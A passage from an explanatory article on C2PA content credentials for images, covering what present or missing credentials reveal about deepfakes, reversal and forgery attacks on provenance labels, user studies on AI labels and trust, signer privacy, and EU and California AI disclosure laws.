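| Deepfake from an open model that never signs | No, because the file has no credential | Only if viewers know that the outlet it imitates normally signs |
| Genuine photograph without a credential | There is no fake, but a validator reports the same result as for the deepfake | No, the photographer needs other evidence |
| AI image with a forged camera credential | No, the image passes as a photograph | No, and the forger benefits from the trust meant for honest photographers |

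A credential therefore exposes an AI-generated file mainly when its maker used a generator that signs and nobody later removed the credential. Supporters increasingly emphasise using credentials to authenticate genuine media instead. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, reports on a media provenance summit held in Tokyo on 13 October 2026 and explains that people once expected signatures to help expose false information, but the practical problem is now how to sign what is genuine. Young and colleagues predict the same shift and say that "certifying reality itself" must be a priority.

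### What a missing credential means

Most images still have no credential. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports that of 31,734 images submitted to an AI image checker run by the Japanese company Uravation, 5.8% had C2PA data and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People probably submit pictures they already doubt, so these figures may not represent images in general. They do suggest that records are useful where they survive, because the checker's visual analysis gave only 39.9% of images with a record of AI generation a score of 70 or more, its threshold for "likely" AI.

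A missing credential is stronger evidence that an image is fake when a larger share of genuine images have credentials. Suppose 1,000 images circulate after a flood, of which 900 are genuine and 100 come from a model that never signs its output. If 5% of the genuine images have credentials, 855 genuine images and 100 fakes have none. An unsigned image then has a 10.5% chance of being fake, compared with 10% for an image picked at random. If 90% of the genuine images have credentials, only 90 genuine images lack them, and the chance that an unsigned image is fake rises to 53%.

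Wider adoption would thus make a missing credential more informative, but it would also give viewers a reason to doubt the last 90 genuine photographs. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as credentials spread. They say that when citizens without access to provenance tools record human rights abuses, judging the recordings may require contextual or forensic evidence.

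### Accurate credentials that mislead

A reversal attack can make a real photograph look synthetic without forging anything. In an example from Young and colleagues, the attacker uploads a genuine photograph to an AI editing tool and uses its "fill" or "erase" feature to make a trivial change. The tool then signs the result with an accurate credential, which records that AI modified part of the image.

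In the six-pixel photograph from the earlier examples, the attack might change only the last pixel, from 75 to 76. A display that reads only the tool's watermark, or reduces the credential to one label, would mark the whole photograph as "AI-generated". A politician caught on camera could then cite that label as evidence that the picture is fake. Young and colleagues note that people increasingly use AI detector results to dismiss authentic content.

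One proposed remedy is for validators to show a thumbnail of the original next to the edited version and mark the region that changed. Viewers could then see, for example, that an edit to a picture of a politician changed only one corner of the sky.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, because erasing a gun from someone's hand may change very few pixels. Young and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard in practice to separate minor touch-ups from edits that change the meaning. Some photo apps also apply AI touch-ups without the user realising.

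Social media feeds have little room for such detail, so the study recommends that platforms let users download the complete manifest or explore it in another tool. This only works on platforms that keep the manifest.

The thumbnail also shows only the image that was loaded into the editing tool. If an attacker uploads an unsigned AI-generated picture and makes a trivial edit, the display will present that picture as the original. Viewers might then conclude that AI changed only one corner of a real photograph.

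### The case for credentials

Supporters argue that signatures make impersonation harder, because anyone can copy a broadcaster's logo but signing as the broadcaster requires its private key. Version 2.0 of the C2PA specification removed the identity of people and organisations from the core standard. According to IPTC, publishers can now add it through a separate identity assertion, backed by IPTC's certificates for verified news publishers. The forgers in the Nikon and Android cases obtained a device's signature, which would not have let them sign as a newsroom.

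Critics can reply that an impersonator could post the fake unsigned instead of forging the broadcaster's signature. Impersonation becomes harder only when viewers expect a credential from that broadcaster and look for it.

A publisher can also use credentials to show which material is its own. Suspilne Ukraine, the country's public broadcaster, launched a beta version of Content Credentials on its website in July 2026, citing the wartime use of manipulated content for disinformation. Readers can open a "cr" mark on a photograph to see who published it and what changes were made. BBC Media Action funded two cameras that sign images as they are taken, and the broadcaster plans to extend the system to audio and video.

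Suspilne has shown that a newsroom can build signing into its work during a war. Its launch announcement gives no evidence on whether readers open the mark or become better at rejecting fakes. Suspilne says there that readers can quickly distinguish its original content from synthetic content, but this is true only of material that still has its credential. Extending the system to television will be harder, because a credential has to survive every step from the camera to the viewer's screen. 小寺 reports that Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but that specialist news-editing programs do not.

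Google argues for wider adoption on the grounds that labelling only AI content can mislead people. Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on some AI images assume that unlabelled images are not AI. Google prefers to distinguish media that has verifiable proof of how it was made from media that does not. The Pixel 10's camera app therefore attaches a credential to every JPEG photograph, including those made without AI.

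Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States social media posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on the AI images, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

As intended, the labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated with AI images. They did so 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. They appeared to treat the label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

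The researchers measured how well participants told true claims from false ones with the formula d′ = z(H) − z(FA). H is the share of true claims that a participant rated as true, FA is the share of false claims rated as true, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives a score of 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone equally likely to misjudge true and false claims, this is a drop from about 59% correct to 58%, so the harm was small.

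The study provides less evidence about reversal attacks. Mistaken labels made no significant difference to how accurately people judged claims with human-made images, but there may have been too few such posts to detect an effect. The study's results support Google's objection to labelling only AI content, but they don't show that Google's alternative works better, because the study tested plain AI labels and not C2PA credentials.

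In late 2024, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed 6,114 people in Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States previews of news articles with different amounts of C2PA provenance information (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*). On a seven-point scale, trust in the news source was 0.13 points higher with only a logo than with no label, 0.29 higher with source details, and 0.50 higher with a full account of verification and edits. In the United States, the logo alone did not raise trust. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more than trusted ones.

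The experiment included no AI-generated images, so it could not test whether the labels helped people spot fakes. The researchers had to generate some of the missing provenance details and used placeholder text for the edits. Trust still rose, which suggests that an equally detailed forged credential would also be persuasive. Trattner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Feng and colleagues (2023), in which C2PA labels helped social media users detect manipulated content but also reduced their trust in credible sources.

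### The case against credentials

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. They call it a promising idea but warn that adopting it too early could worsen misinformation, because people may trust false content and dismiss legitimate content. They also say promotional materials and public statements have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers.

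*Forging and Tampering with C2PA Content Credentials on Synthetic Media* shows how a newsroom could be misled. After Nikon revoked the certificate behind one of Horshack's forgeries, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid. Credentials that expire within a year, as the one from Arizona's pilot program did, also don't suit election records, which US law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

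Some supporters accept part of this criticism. Lynch and Hanna write that credentials are not the only solution for identifying where media came from, and Young and colleagues advise showing the public only high-confidence results to limit overreliance. Golaszewski and colleagues want further changes before policymakers rely on C2PA, including mandatory revocation checks, consistent validators and independent security audits.

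Even with better validators, viewers would still have to judge the signer and the content. A developer at Suspilne said that users should not have to understand cryptography to know whether they can trust an image. An editor can treat a credential as one piece of evidence and call the photographer, but a reader who sees only a badge has little other evidence. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026), in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem*, similarly argue that provenance improves transparency and accountability, but that people must still decide for themselves what to believe.

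Critics also worry about people whose genuine media has no credential. Google's division does not treat unsigned media as fake, and a careful interface could show only that its history is unknown. Readers may still take an unknown history as a sign that the media is fake. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment drew conclusions about a claim from a label that described only how the image was made. Neither that experiment nor Trattner and colleagues' tested whether people become suspicious of unsigned photographs once most photographs have credentials.

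Signing can also endanger the person who signs. If a phone used the same key for every photograph, someone could compare the keys and link a picture posted anonymously to one posted under the photographer's real name. Pixel phones avoid this by using a separate certificate for each photograph, which Google's servers issue without requiring a user account.

Other parts of the protection depend on Google following its own policies, such as not logging IP addresses that could connect a certificate to a user. Separate certificates also can't hide identifying details in the picture or in its recorded time and location. A protester who photographs police violence may have good reason not to sign the photo, but viewers might then distrust it even though it is genuine.

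### Disclosure laws

Lawmakers have begun to require marks on AI-generated media while this dispute continues. Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets transparency duties for companies that provide or deploy AI systems. At the start of August 2026, Daws (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* that the article was in force. Providers must make synthetic text, images, audio and video detectable through machine-readable marks, as far as technically feasible. Generators on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Companies that do not comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

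Maxwell (2026), in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, reports that the first duties under California's AI Transparency Act took effect alongside the EU's. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000, which amended the California act, became law on 30 September and applied immediately. The original act covered only generators with more than one million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. It also rewrote the duties on provenance and detection.

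In January 2026, Young and colleagues described the California act as it stood before SB 1000. Providers had to offer users a visible label and put a hidden disclosure, with details such as the provider's name and the creation date, in all AI-generated content. The label and the disclosure had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. From January 2027, large platforms would have to keep and display provenance data where feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders would have to offer users a provenance option.

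Young and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently meet the "extraordinarily difficult to remove" standard. Novices can strip manifests, and they can erase visible marks with widely available tools. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, but the researchers cite a winning entry in a 2024 research competition that removed them almost perfectly with little damage to the image. Combining a manifest with a watermark would stop many casual users but not a sophisticated attacker. The law's phrase "to the extent technically feasible" may spare companies from an impossible duty, but it also means the law cannot guarantee lasting marks.

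People who run open models themselves don't have to remove a mark, because they can generate media without one. Starting in January 2027, the earlier California text would have prohibited hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that did not add durable disclosures. Such a rule could make these generators harder to find, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

Young and colleagues also warn that disclosure laws could spread unreliable information. A law requiring platforms to display any provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard might cover ordinary photo metadata, which is unsigned and which anyone can edit. An attacker could change the date on an old disaster photograph, and a platform following the law might show the false date. They recommend that platforms look for ways to separate secure from insecure provenance data, and ask lawmakers to recognise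 the difference.
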